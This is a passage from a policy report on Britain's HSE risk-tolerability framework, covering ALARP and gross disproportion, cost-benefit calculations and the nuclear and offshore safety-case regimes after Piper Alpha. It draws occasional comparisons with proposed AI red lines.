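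HSE thinks each test fails when used alone. Regulators who apply only the equity test may plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. The utility test ignores moral objections and puts no upper bound on risk. The technology test would force a furniture maker to keep its factory as clean as a medicine factory.

HSE says that the equity test essentially governs the unacceptable region, the utility test predominates in the other two, and the technology test plays a supporting part in all three. Suppose a new plant would earn a billion pounds but expose one family next door to a 1 in 500 chance of death each year. The plant might pass a utility test because the gains are so large, but it would fail the equity test because other people's gains do not cancel the family's right to protection.

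The claim describes how HSE applies the limits better than how it chose them. The figure for workers came from the risk that people in dangerous jobs already tolerated, and the Canvey figure came from a political decision about an existing site. HSE's stricter advice on new housing depends partly on the cost of refusing the housing. It is not obvious why an unconditional right would be ten times weaker for a worker than for a neighbour, though HSE could reply that workers are paid and have more choice.

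Once the limit is in place, however, a company cannot exceed it because it can't afford to comply. In the nuclear document, HSE wrote that employers must meet a basic standard for the more serious risks, even if doing so puts them out of business. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a paper giving the personal views of HSE official William Holmes, quotes an official policy that some irreducible risks may be too serious to permit "irrespective of the economic consequences".

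### What HSE bans outright

HSE recognises two kinds of intolerable risk. One is a risk so high and so difficult to control that nobody could be confident any reasonable precaution would work. The other is a risk that society will not accept even if experts think the precautions are adequate. Most people may doubt that everyone will follow the precautions, or believe that nobody should run the risk at all.

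The chemical 2-naphthylamine is an example of a risk that is too difficult to control. It is a potent carcinogen that can turn directly from a solid into a vapour, so it is very hard to keep workers from breathing it in. Regulations banned its manufacture and use for any purpose in 1967, and later regulations kept the ban. HSE explained keeping it partly on the grounds that, because there are accepted alternatives, the effort needed to control the chemical would be disproportionate. Even an outright ban can therefore depend partly on weighing costs, a step that HSE says belongs mainly to the lower regions.

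Raw lead glazes, which poisoned pottery workers, are another example. Manufacturers developed glazes with less lead, and learned to melt lead compounds into glass and grind it up so that the body absorbed much less of the metal. Using these glazes became good practice, and regulations then banned any glaze that was not "leadless" or "low solubility". Nobody had to stop making pots because of the ban. By 2001 very few pottery workers had to leave lead work because of high blood lead levels.

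The example of a risk that society will not accept is employing anyone under 18 in certain jobs in lead smelting, lead refining and the manufacture of lead-acid batteries. Regulations in 1998 continued an old ban on this, which began mainly for ethical reasons, and public consultation showed that people still wanted it. Adults could do the same work under controls, except for women who could have children, because lead is more dangerous to a foetus than to an adult. Newer regulations date from 2002, and HSE's *Consultations Hub* listed a consultation on their exposure limits in 2026.

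HSE says such bans are rare, partly because modern technology can control most risks and partly because stricter regulation can often reassure the public. For example, after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that sell certain adventure activities. The historical risk of death was low, and regulators normally reserve licensing for activities such as running nuclear plants or storing explosives. But the public expected a very high standard of care for young people, and licensing met that concern without a ban. HSE still requires dutyholders to get its consent before they begin certain high-risk activities that worry society.

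### How close the top region comes to a red line

HSE's unacceptable region resembles an AI red line because it rules risks out whatever the benefits, but HSE allows exceptions. Its example is emergency services, who may have to take such risks for a short time to save lives. This exception is narrow and easy to defend, but it is still made for the sake of a benefit.

The provision for "exceptional reasons" is much wider, because HSE's account of the triangle includes no test for what counts as exceptional. William Holmes reproduces a version in which such a risk cannot be justified "save in extraordinary circumstances", which is no more precise. HSE also accepts that what is tolerable may differ in peace and war. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous AI system could make the same argument, and a rule that allowed this exception would not be a red line.

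HSE set the limit for workers in large groups and allowed exceptions for "fairly exceptional" groups such as divers. When HSE finds a risk intolerable, it undertakes only to consider a ban. Sometimes a ban would not be enough. For example, banning asbestos does not remove it from old buildings, so somebody still has to take it out before demolition.

Specific regulations come closer to a red line than the unacceptable region does. Holmes distinguishes duties that apply only so far as is reasonably practicable from absolute ones, such as an employer's duty to keep workers' radiation doses below the legal limits. An employer who exceeds a dose limit cannot use the cost of compliance as a defence. The ban on 2-naphthylamine is even simpler to apply, because an inspector who finds a factory making it doesn't need to estimate anyone's chance of death. Anyone who wanted an absolute AI red line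 within the British framework would have to persuade ministers to write it into regulations like these, because the unacceptable region leaves room to argue about how large a risk is and whether to allow an exception.

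## The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable

HSE's upper limits rarely constrain workplaces, so at most of them the duty to reduce risk matters more than the ban on intolerable risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 does not define "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), the phrase that limits this duty. Its accepted meaning comes from a coal mine case that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 under a much older Act.

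### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a mass of material fell from the side wall and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay, and nobody had supported it with timber or a lining. *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, attributes the fall to a fossilised tree that formed a "glassy slant", a patch of slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it.

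The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach, as a legal charity explains in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017). The judges in *Edwards* had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant.

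Lord Justice Asquith noted that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", so an owner need not do everything that engineers could do. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". For a mine road, the risk is the chance of a fall and the harm it would do to the men underneath. The sacrifice might be the price of the timber, the shifts lost while men set it and the nuisance of working around it. If the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk, the owner must still do the work. He has an excuse only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

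Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should carry. So a mine owner might have to pay for timber supports on a busy road under unstable rock, even if the same cost would excuse him from supporting a road that one man walks once a month.

HSE's main ALARP guidance treats the gross disproportion test as a bias towards safety. The presumption is that the dutyholder will adopt a precaution unless it has a good reason not to. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for new staff, gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't. Most decisions fall between these extremes, where the courts have given little guidance and HSE offers no formula.

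### The accused has to prove it

Edwards was a civil case, but breach of the 1974 Act is a crime, and in a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove every part of the offence. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40*, however, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did to reduce the risk. The prosecution still has to show that the employer exposed somebody to a risk.

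In 1975 an MP, Mr Skeet, asked the government to put the burden of proof back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused. Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof* records his reply that defendants would already have considered what precautions were practicable, because their duty required it. A company that never weighed the precautions against the risk has to do so after the accident, in front of a court that knows what went wrong.

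Section 40 partly addresses Kennedy's point that a vague standard may deter less than a clear rule, because the company has to use its own engineers to explain why it did no more to reduce the risk. An AI developer under the same rule would have to prove that no further safeguard was reasonably practicable, and the regulator would not need to know the model as well as the developer does.

### The challenge from the European Commission

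The European Commission thought the British wording was too lenient on employers. A 1989 directive gave employers a duty to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work" and did not mention practicability. The Commission complained in 1997 and took Britain to court in 2005 (case C-127/05).

In the European Court of Justice case *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission accepted that no workplace is perfectly safe but argued that an employer remains responsible for any harm that occurs there. The directive let states make exceptions only for events such as unforeseeable accidents beyond the employer's control. The Commission also objected to counting cost, since the directive's preamble said safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". It pointed out that Britain and Ireland had asked unsuccessfully for the words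 "reasonably practicable" when governments were drafting the directive.

Britain replied that its law made every employer automatically liable to criminal penalties, with one narrow defence. Courts judged that defence objectively and ignored the employer's finances. Britain also argued that criminal penalties deter employers better than damages, because employers can insure against damages.

The Court dismissed the case on 14 June 2007. It held that the directive created a general duty of safety but did not require states to make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. The Commission had also conceded that an employer might rightly judge a risk too small to need any precaution. It then could not explain clearly what the absolute duty it argued for required, apart from liability once somebody was hurt.

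The Court found only that the European Commission had not proved its case, not that the British test protects workers well. Bill Callaghan, who chaired the Health and Safety Commission, went further in HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), saying that Britain had "the best occupational safety record in Europe". Britain had also cited its accident statistics in court, but the judges did not base their decision on them.

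### What goes into each scale

A dutyholder may count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safeguard, and of training people to use it. It may also count lost output, for instance if a new guard slows a machine. It has to subtract whatever the safeguard saves, such as lower running costs or avoided damage to the plant.

Neither the dutyholder's ability to pay nor the project's financial viability counts, because HSE says it must give all companies a level playing field. Otherwise, a struggling chemical works could lawfully run a more dangerous plant than a richer competitor and gain an advantage from doing so.

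Companies can still inflate the costs they are entitled to count, so HSE tells inspectors what to look for. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* rules out "gold plating", which means costing a deluxe version of the safeguard to make it look unaffordable. It also excludes costs that fall on other people and the full value of production that a shutdown only delays. If an oil company stops a platform for a month to fit a safeguard, it can still extract and sell the oil later, so it may claim mainly the interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs. A company that refuses mainly because of lost production should also show that it could not have fitted the safeguard during planned maintenance.

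On the benefit side, the dutyholder must count every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community, including the risk of injury and illness as well as death. A safeguard bought to prevent fires may also reduce workers' exposure to fumes, and the dutyholder must count both benefits.

Some safeguards move a risk to other people. An extractor fan protects workers from fumes but blows the fumes towards the neighbours, so HSE subtracts the neighbours' added risk from the fan's benefit. If a safeguard creates a new hazard, HSE treats it separately. Screens that protect passers-by from falling objects expose the scaffolders who put them up to a fall, so the builders must reduce that risk too. If the scaffolders' risk would still exceed the risk to passers-by after both had been properly controlled, the builders should not put up the screens.

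When a company has several reasonably practicable options, HSE expects it to choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost, even if another is cheaper. For new plants, HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in design* recommends starting with the safest practicable design and moving to the next safest only if the first is not reasonably practicable. An old plant may end up with more risk than a new one because refitting costs more and the plant has fewer years left to benefit from it.

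HSE says it could not stop a business by rejecting a design the business needs to achieve its essential purpose. It could only ask how to make the design safer. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but the duty still mainly governs how a company pursues an activity. The unacceptable region and outright bans address whether the company should pursue it at all.

### Good practice comes first

Few employers do this arithmetic. In most cases, HSE compares what a company does with good practice, meaning the control measures that HSE recognises as satisfying the law for a given hazard. HSE settles these measures through discussion with employers, trade unions, trade associations and others, and many appear in official codes. A company that follows good practice fully relevant to its hazards still has the legal duty, but it need not work out the risks and costs again, because those who agreed the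 practice already weighed them.

A company may use a different method if it can show that the method is at least as effective, but it cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue for something weaker. HSE also warns companies that common practice in an industry is not necessarily good practice. Where no good practice exists, as with some new technologies, the company must follow whatever partly relevant practice there is, then consider what more it can do, comparing risk and sacrifice directly.

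Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. ONR has published a policy on how they should use good practice, in response to a government review. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) shares a page with ONR's explanation that good practice is a regulatory concept and that the law does not prescribe it.

This part of the system is open to something like the ceiling-as-floor objection. HSE tells its staff that ALARP does not require standards to rise continually. If a few employers exceed good practice, inspectors should not enforce the higher standard on others until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. An employer that has gone beyond good practice may drop back to it. An ordinary company that meets the recognised standard can therefore often stop there, much as critics expect an AI developer to stop at a red line.

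The recognised standard of good practice can change without a new law. Dutyholders and HSE must both keep good practice under review, and new technology can make a stricter standard reasonably practicable. HSE expects a new installation to be at least as safe as the best existing practice for comparable work, and its design guidance encourages inspectors to ask whether one company's "best practice" has become good practice for all. How quickly the standard rises therefore depends a great deal on how hard the regulator works to raise it.

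### The price of a death and the disproportion factor

For large or unusual hazards, a company may have to express both the cost and the benefit of a safeguard in money. The benefit is the number of deaths the safeguard should prevent multiplied by the value of preventing a fatality. This value is an average for small changes in risk. If a safeguard removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death on average, though nobody can identify the person saved.

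The latest figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, in 2025 prices. About £1.7 million of this is the human cost, and the rest is financial, such as lost output. Spread over the 100,000 people, the total is less than £23 each. HSE's checklist for inspectors still uses a 2003 value of £1,336,800, doubled for deaths from cancer.

The disproportion factor turns Asquith's word "gross" into a number. A company may refuse a safeguard if the safeguard's cost, divided by the value of its benefits, is greater than the factor. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis amounts to using a factor of 1, since it rejects anything that costs more than its benefits are worth.

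Nobody has set an official factor. HSE still publishes rules of thumb from its 1987 submission to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from HSE's major hazards division, used at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region, and left everything in between to professional judgement. The checklist, by contrast, calls a factor above 10 "unlikely" in its example of a chemical explosion. HSE therefore hasn't settled whether 10 is near the maximum or is the minimum for the most serious cases.

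### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose engineers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident at a chemical works that would kill 50 people. That is half HSE's societal limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for such an accident, so the works is not in the unacceptable region on that criterion. A safeguard costing £1 million would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 a year for the plant's remaining 25 years.

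The safeguard lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 0.0001 − 0.00001 = 0.00009. Multiplying this by 50 deaths and 25 years gives 0.1125 expected deaths averted. At £2 million per death averted, the benefit is worth £225,000.

The safeguard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it costs £1 million, about 4.4 times its benefit of £225,000. The works must still install it if the disproportion factor is 4.5 or more, which is plausible for a risk this close to the limit. If HSE recognised the safeguard as good practice, the works would have to install it, or something equally effective, regardless of the calculation.

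The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Value of the deaths averted | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| As above, £2 million a death | £225,000 | 4.4 |
| HSE's latest value, £2,264,000 a death | £254,700 | 3.9 |
| Future benefits discounted at 1.5% a year | about £186,000 | 5.4 |
| Accident ten times rarer, with and without the safeguard | £22,500 | 44 |
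| Accident ten times more frequent, with and without the safeguard | £2,250,000 | 0.4 |

The choice of money value matters much less than the estimated accident frequency. HSE's major hazards division warned that such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If this estimate were ten times too high, the works could easily justify refusing the safeguard. If it were ten times too low, the safeguard would be worth its cost on any test, and the works would already be in the unacceptable region.

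HSE tries to stop companies from exploiting this uncertainty. It usually expects them to vary their inputs and show that the conclusion still holds. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a ratio of cost to benefit that exceeds the permitted ratio by a smaller factor is not a compelling reason to refuse a safeguard. With a disproportion factor of 3, for example, the works could not rely on a ratio of 4.4 unless its inputs were already cautious. The major hazards division told inspectors to apply the precautionary principle where serious harm is plausible and the science is too uncertain to rule out a safeguard on cost.

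Even so, the method can put a low monetary value on preventing rare disasters. In HSE's own example, an explosion with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year would kill 20 people and injure 340. At the 2003 values, eliminating that risk for 25 years is worth £9,283. Multiplying by a factor of 10 gives about £93,000, the most the company might reasonably have to spend. A developer who persuaded a regulator that an AI catastrophe was extremely unlikely could use the same arithmetic to refuse expensive safeguards, unless the number of possible deaths was enormous.

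### Risks that are already low

The duty still applies in the broadly acceptable region. In a second invented example, a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 2 million chance of death a year, half the level at which HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable. Over 25 years that amounts to 0.0125 expected deaths, and preventing them is worth £25,000 at £2 million per death. If the plant could remove the risk for £10,000, the law would require it to do so, because the benefit would exceed the cost even without any bias towards safety. If removing the risk cost £500,000, the plant could refuse, because the cost would be 20 times the benefit.

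HSE's major hazards division took the same view of risks close to this region. It told inspectors that a company must install a safeguard that costs no more than the value of its benefits, and suggested that the same might apply when the cost is twice that value. In practice, inspectors seldom look for improvements once a risk is low, so a company may neglect a cheap safeguard for years before anyone notices. If somebody then dies, the company would struggle to defend itself under section 40.

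### The proposal to drop gross disproportion

The phrase "gross disproportion" appears in Asquith's judgment but not in the 1974 Act. In Quantum v Baker, a 2011 Supreme Court case about workers' hearing loss, one senior judge called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" because the employer only has to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes the passage in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, which discusses a government taskforce that wants to act on the judge's objection.

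The taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported on nuclear regulation in November 2025. It recommended regulations under the 1974 Act that would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that ministers expect to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. By the end of September 2026, only 10 recommendations had made significant headway, and clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late, according to a Centre for British Progress analysis reported by Wangmo.

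Under Edwards, the chemical company in the first example must explain why spending 4.4 times the value of the benefit is grossly too much. Its argument would be much easier under a test of proportion, though the outcome would depend on how regulators and courts read "proportionate". Anyone who applies ALARP to AI will have to say which test they mean.

### SFAIRP, ALARA and "as far as possible"

HSE treats SFAIRP and ALARP as the same test. Lawyers must use whichever term appears in the relevant legislation, usually SFAIRP, while engineers prefer ALARP. The emphasis differs slightly, because SFAIRP describes what the dutyholder does and ALARP describes the risk that remains. Some people in Australia, which adopted the British wording in its 2011 safety law, think the two terms set different legal tests.

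Medical device law in the European Union uses a stricter phrase, requiring manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. Cost alone does not excuse leaving out a safeguard. If a £1 million alarm made a heart pump safer without making it less useful, the maker would have to fit it, however few deaths it prevented. A maker can leave out a second alarm that adds nothing to the first, or a safeguard that would interfere with a better one.

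ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is the equivalent principle in radiation protection, and many people use the term interchangeably with ALARP. American regulations define it as making every reasonable effort to keep exposures "as far below the dose limits in this part as is practical". Epstein quotes this definition in *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA*, which attacks the principle. ALARA applies only to radiation doses, whereas ALARP applies to any risk. The American definition also lists economics as a consideration, but does not require a cost to be grossly disproportionate before an operator can refuse it.

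The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed abolishing ALARA while keeping the dose limits unchanged. The Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark* (2026) reports that a "graded approach" would replace it, with stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a second rule, on a motorway with a 55 mph limit, telling people to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. In his interview for Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), he asked whether that meant 50, 45 or 25, and said that drivers, police officers and courts would all give different answers.

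His complaint would apply to ALARP too if companies had only the Edwards test to guide them. In Britain, most companies can learn what is expected of them from good practice, which removes much of the uncertainty. The uncertainty remains for unusual hazards, and under section 40 a prosecuted company must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

Nieh says that the NRC is not lowering the standard of safety. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the newspaper that plants would not "let everything run up to the limits", and the NRC notes that work in areas of high radiation is slower and more expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases, though still under the cap. The change would keep the same limits but remove the general duty to stay as far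 below them as is reasonable. If the NRC adopts it, researchers will be able to compare American doses before and after.

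## How nuclear and offshore regulators enforce the framework

At most workplaces, a company has to prove it did everything reasonably practicable only if it faces prosecution, usually after an injury. Operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil and gas installations must make that case to a regulator's satisfaction before they can start work.

### The nuclear site licence

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and only a corporate body can hold one. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the regulator first assesses the company's management, its safety culture and whether the site suits the plant. It prefers to grant the licence early, even before the safety case is complete, because the licence gives it control over construction.

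ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) notes that ONR has discretion to decide which conditions are necessary or desirable for safety, so it does not need a new Act of Parliament to impose one. Breaking a condition is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine or a prison sentence. The licensee remains responsible for the site after the plant closes, until the remaining radioactivity gives the most exposed person less than a 1 in a million chance of death a year.

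Condition 23 requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case and to identify the limits for running the plant safely, such as a maximum temperature. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. An operator might claim that the core will stay cool if a main pipe breaks. The argument might be that the plant has two separate emergency pumps, either of which can supply enough water. The evidence would include test records for the pumps and calculations showing that one fire could not disable both.

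ONR also expects several independent layers of protection. The first prevents faults, and the next ones catch a fault early, keep it from becoming an accident and limit the damage from a severe accident. The last layer is the emergency services outside the site. For accidents that could release a lot of radioactivity, or release it before people nearby could take shelter, the draft asks operators of the more hazardous plants for "practical elimination". They must show either that the accident is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. This is the closest the nuclear regime comes to a red line, and it still depends on a judgement about probability.

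ONR expects operators to err on the side of safety when the facts are uncertain, but it recommends realistic estimates for severe accidents. It warns that if engineers assume such an accident will destroy all the remaining equipment, no extra safeguard will seem worth installing.

Condition 15 requires periodic reviews of the whole plant, which should look at least ten years ahead. The operator has to compare the plant with modern standards, including those introduced after its design, and consider whether it could reasonably close the gaps. The operator of an old reactor therefore has to justify any extra risk again at each review.

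ONR doesn't apply the framework to sabotage or theft, because numerical risk estimates are of little use against an intelligent adversary who plans. For security, it makes qualitative judgements about the threat and how attractive and vulnerable each target is.

### Targets for a person and targets for a site

ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), usually called the SAPs, translated the triangle into nine numerical targets. Most of them have two values. The basic safety level (BSL) separates the unacceptable region from the tolerable region, and the basic safety objective (BSO) separates the tolerable region from the broadly acceptable region. The table gives three of the measures, whose values are unchanged in the 2026 draft.

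| What ONR measures | BSL | BSO |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk that a radiation accident at the site kills a particular person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Yearly risk of accidents at the site that eventually kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Yearly frequency of accidents at one facility that could give someone off the site a dose above 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

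A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, and the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources.

The first and third rows have the same numbers, but the first is the risk to a person and the third is the frequency of large accidents at a plant. Suppose a plant has a serious accident once in 2,000 years on average, and each accident has a 1 in 10 chance of killing a particular neighbour, depending on the wind. The neighbour's risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the BSL in the first row. But if the dose off the site could exceed 1,000 millisieverts, the plant would fail the test in the third row by a factor of five.

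The limit in the second row is much stricter than HSE's general criterion for societal risk. If an accident twice as deadly must be half as likely, HSE's criterion works out at 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths. ONR also counts people who die of cancer years later.

A few BSLs are legal radiation dose limits from the Ionising Radiations Regulations, and the rest are guidance for inspectors. ONR says that no law requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable, and that the legal duty is to reduce it to ALARP. Most proposals for AI red lines would instead put the upper limit into law and leave conduct below it to the developer.

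ONR doesn't automatically close a plant that exceeds a BSL. It assumes that more safeguards are very probably reasonably practicable, and it sets a very high bar for claims of gross disproportion. The operator may continue only if it shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. Otherwise ONR considers shutting the plant or restricting the work.

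Closure would not remove the danger at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, where old ponds and silos hold radioactive waste. Mike Finnerty of ONR told a committee of the UK Parliament that doing nothing there was not acceptable, because the buildings are ageing and the risk keeps rising. Workers have to break into the old structures to remove the waste, which temporarily raises the risk. ONR may allow such work to exceed a BSL for a time if that BSL is not a legal limit, and may prefer a simple safeguard now to a better one that would delay the work for years.

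When inspectors find that a risk is below the BSO, they generally check only that the operator's estimate is sound. In 2024 ONR described this as a way to save its own resources and "not a green light" for operators to ignore ALARP.

### A nuclear decision from proposal to sanction

Suppose a reactor operator finds in a periodic review that an earthquake might disable its emergency pumps, and that a new reactor would have stronger ones. ONR treats the standard for a new design as the benchmark, and the operator has to move towards it unless it can show that the effort and expense would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Its engineers therefore list the options, such as bracing the existing pumps, buying new ones or adding another elsewhere, and propose the safest one that is reasonably practicable.

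The operator then revises its safety case, has independent reviewers challenge it and submits it to ONR if the change needs permission. ONR can set a "hold point", at which work stops until the operator meets agreed criteria. If restarting the reactor is a hold point, the operator loses income every day until ONR allows the restart.

The burden of proof is on the operator throughout. If it wants only to brace the old pumps, it has to explain why the cost of new ones would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. ONR does not have to prove that they would be worth the money. ONR accepts that doing too many jobs at once can be dangerous, so an operator may spread improvements out, but it has to justify the timing of each one as well as the choice.

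ONR makes two separate decisions. It first judges whether the operator has reduced the risk ALARP, counting only the risk and sacrifice that belong to the operator's own business. If the operator has fallen short, ONR then decides how to respond. Here it can consider how large the shortfall is and whether delay would raise the risk at another site. It can also consider the operator's record, but only as a reason for a tougher response. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that an operator may fall short of full compliance and still get permission to proceed.

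In the pump example, ONR might let the reactor restart with braced pumps while the operator orders new ones. If the operator refused to do anything, ONR could withhold permission, order improvements by a certain date or prohibit the activity. In England and Wales it can also prosecute if the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and prosecution is in the public interest. In Scotland the public prosecutor decides whether to prosecute. In court, section 40 would again put the burden of proof on the operator.

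### What Piper Alpha showed

Offshore oil and gas companies worked under a different system until fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that Occidental Petroleum ran about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster*, in November 1990.

On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a safety valve from one of two pumps that handled condensate, a light, very flammable liquid, and covered the opening with a metal plate. The other pump failed that night. Cullen concluded that the night shift probably started the first pump without knowing the valve was missing, and that condensate leaked past the plate and exploded.

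The explosion broke through walls that could resist fire but not a blast, and started an oil fire. Crews on neighbouring platforms, which shared a pipeline with Piper Alpha, kept pumping oil. About 20 minutes later a gas pipeline burst in the heat, and the fire became too large to fight. The platform's fire pumps could not start automatically because staff had switched them to manual control to protect divers in the water.

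Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, which could not land because of the smoke. Nobody in charge organised an escape, and smoke and gas killed most of the people who stayed there. Of the 226 people on the platform, 165 died, and so did two members of a rescue boat's crew. Many of the 61 survivors had decided for themselves to leave the block and climb down or jump into the sea.

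Occidental had a written system for recording equipment that was out of service, but its staff did not follow it properly. Its managers knew that a long gas fire could destroy the platform but thought it too unlikely to need further protection. Inspectors from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for oil production as well as safety, had visited Piper Alpha weeks before the disaster and missed these failings. Cullen thought their inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

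Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The main one was that the operator of every installation should have to submit a safety case to the regulator. Cullen wanted the operator to show that it had a sound system for managing safety, had identified the major hazards and had reduced their risks to ALARP. He also wanted regulations to set goals where possible, because detailed equipment rules encouraged companies to comply with them instead of looking for dangers. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE in 1991.

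Prosecutors never charged Occidental over the Piper Alpha disaster. The threat of punishment was weak, and any punishment would have come only after the harm was done. This is a reason to make operators defend their precautions in advance.

### The offshore safety case and the temporary refuge

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put Cullen's main proposal into law. Operators could not run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case, and existing platforms had until November 1995 to obtain acceptance. Operators also had to follow the procedures described in the safety case. HSE accepts a safety case when it is satisfied with the operator's approach to controlling major hazards. Acceptance does not transfer responsibility to HSE or guarantee that the platform is safe.

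Under the 1992 regulations, operators had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. New regulations in 2005 let a safety case last for the life of the installation, but required the operator to keep it up to date and review it thoroughly at least every five years. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the European Union passed a directive on offshore safety, which led to another set of regulations in 2015. These regulations now apply to most British waters and also cover environmental damage from major accidents.

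Safety cases must also cover the temporary refuge, a place where the crew can shelter while managers assess an emergency and organise an escape. The operator states how long the refuge will protect people, perhaps an hour, and estimates how often an accident would make it unusable sooner. HSE's guidance sets the upper limit for that frequency at about 1 in 1,000 a year. Over 25 years, a refuge at the limit would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of becoming unusable too soon in an accident. This limit applies to the installation, unlike ONR's limit on individual risk.

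In its guidance, HSE asks an operator whose estimate is close to the limit of 1 in 1,000 for convincing arguments that reducing the risk further is not practicable. HSE did not intend operators to aim for the limit.

### An offshore decision from proposal to sanction

In this example with invented numbers, 100 people work on a platform with a gas pipeline like the one that burst at Piper Alpha. The operator's engineers estimate that the chance of losing the refuge is 1 in 2,000 a year, half the limit. An £8 million valve on the seabed could cut off the gas and reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000.

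If a failure of the refuge would kill everyone inside, the valve would prevent 0.0004 × 100 = 0.04 deaths a year on average, or one death over 25 years. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the valve costs four times its benefit. An operator that only had to stay below the limit would leave the valve out. An operator with a duty to reduce risk ALARP would have to convince HSE that a ratio of four is grossly disproportionate when the refuge is so close to the limit, and the operator would probably fail. Its best argument might be that the seabed work would endanger divers, because HSE would count their risk against the valve's benefit.

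The operator either proposes a safety measure or explains why it has rejected it, and HSE's specialists test the explanation. HSE can stop a new platform from starting production by refusing to accept its safety case. On an existing platform, HSE can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for putting a breach right, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that could cause serious injury. The operator can appeal against either notice to an employment tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force. If HSE prosecutes, the operator has to prove that the measure was not reasonably practicable.

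### Guidance under revision

Both regulators are revising the guidance their inspectors use. HSE has not said when it will finish reviewing its ALARP guidelines, which date from 2001 and have hardly changed since 2003.

Nuclear guidance is changing more quickly. The UK government published *Ways of Working* in November 2025 after discussions with operators and regulators. It sets out one overarching principle and nine supporting ones, in response to complaints that operators struggle to know when "enough evidence is enough". The government encourages operators and regulators to consider accepting relevant good practice without new studies, and to watch for cautious assumptions that add up until an assessment no longer reflects the real chance of harm. It says the principles add no new requirements.

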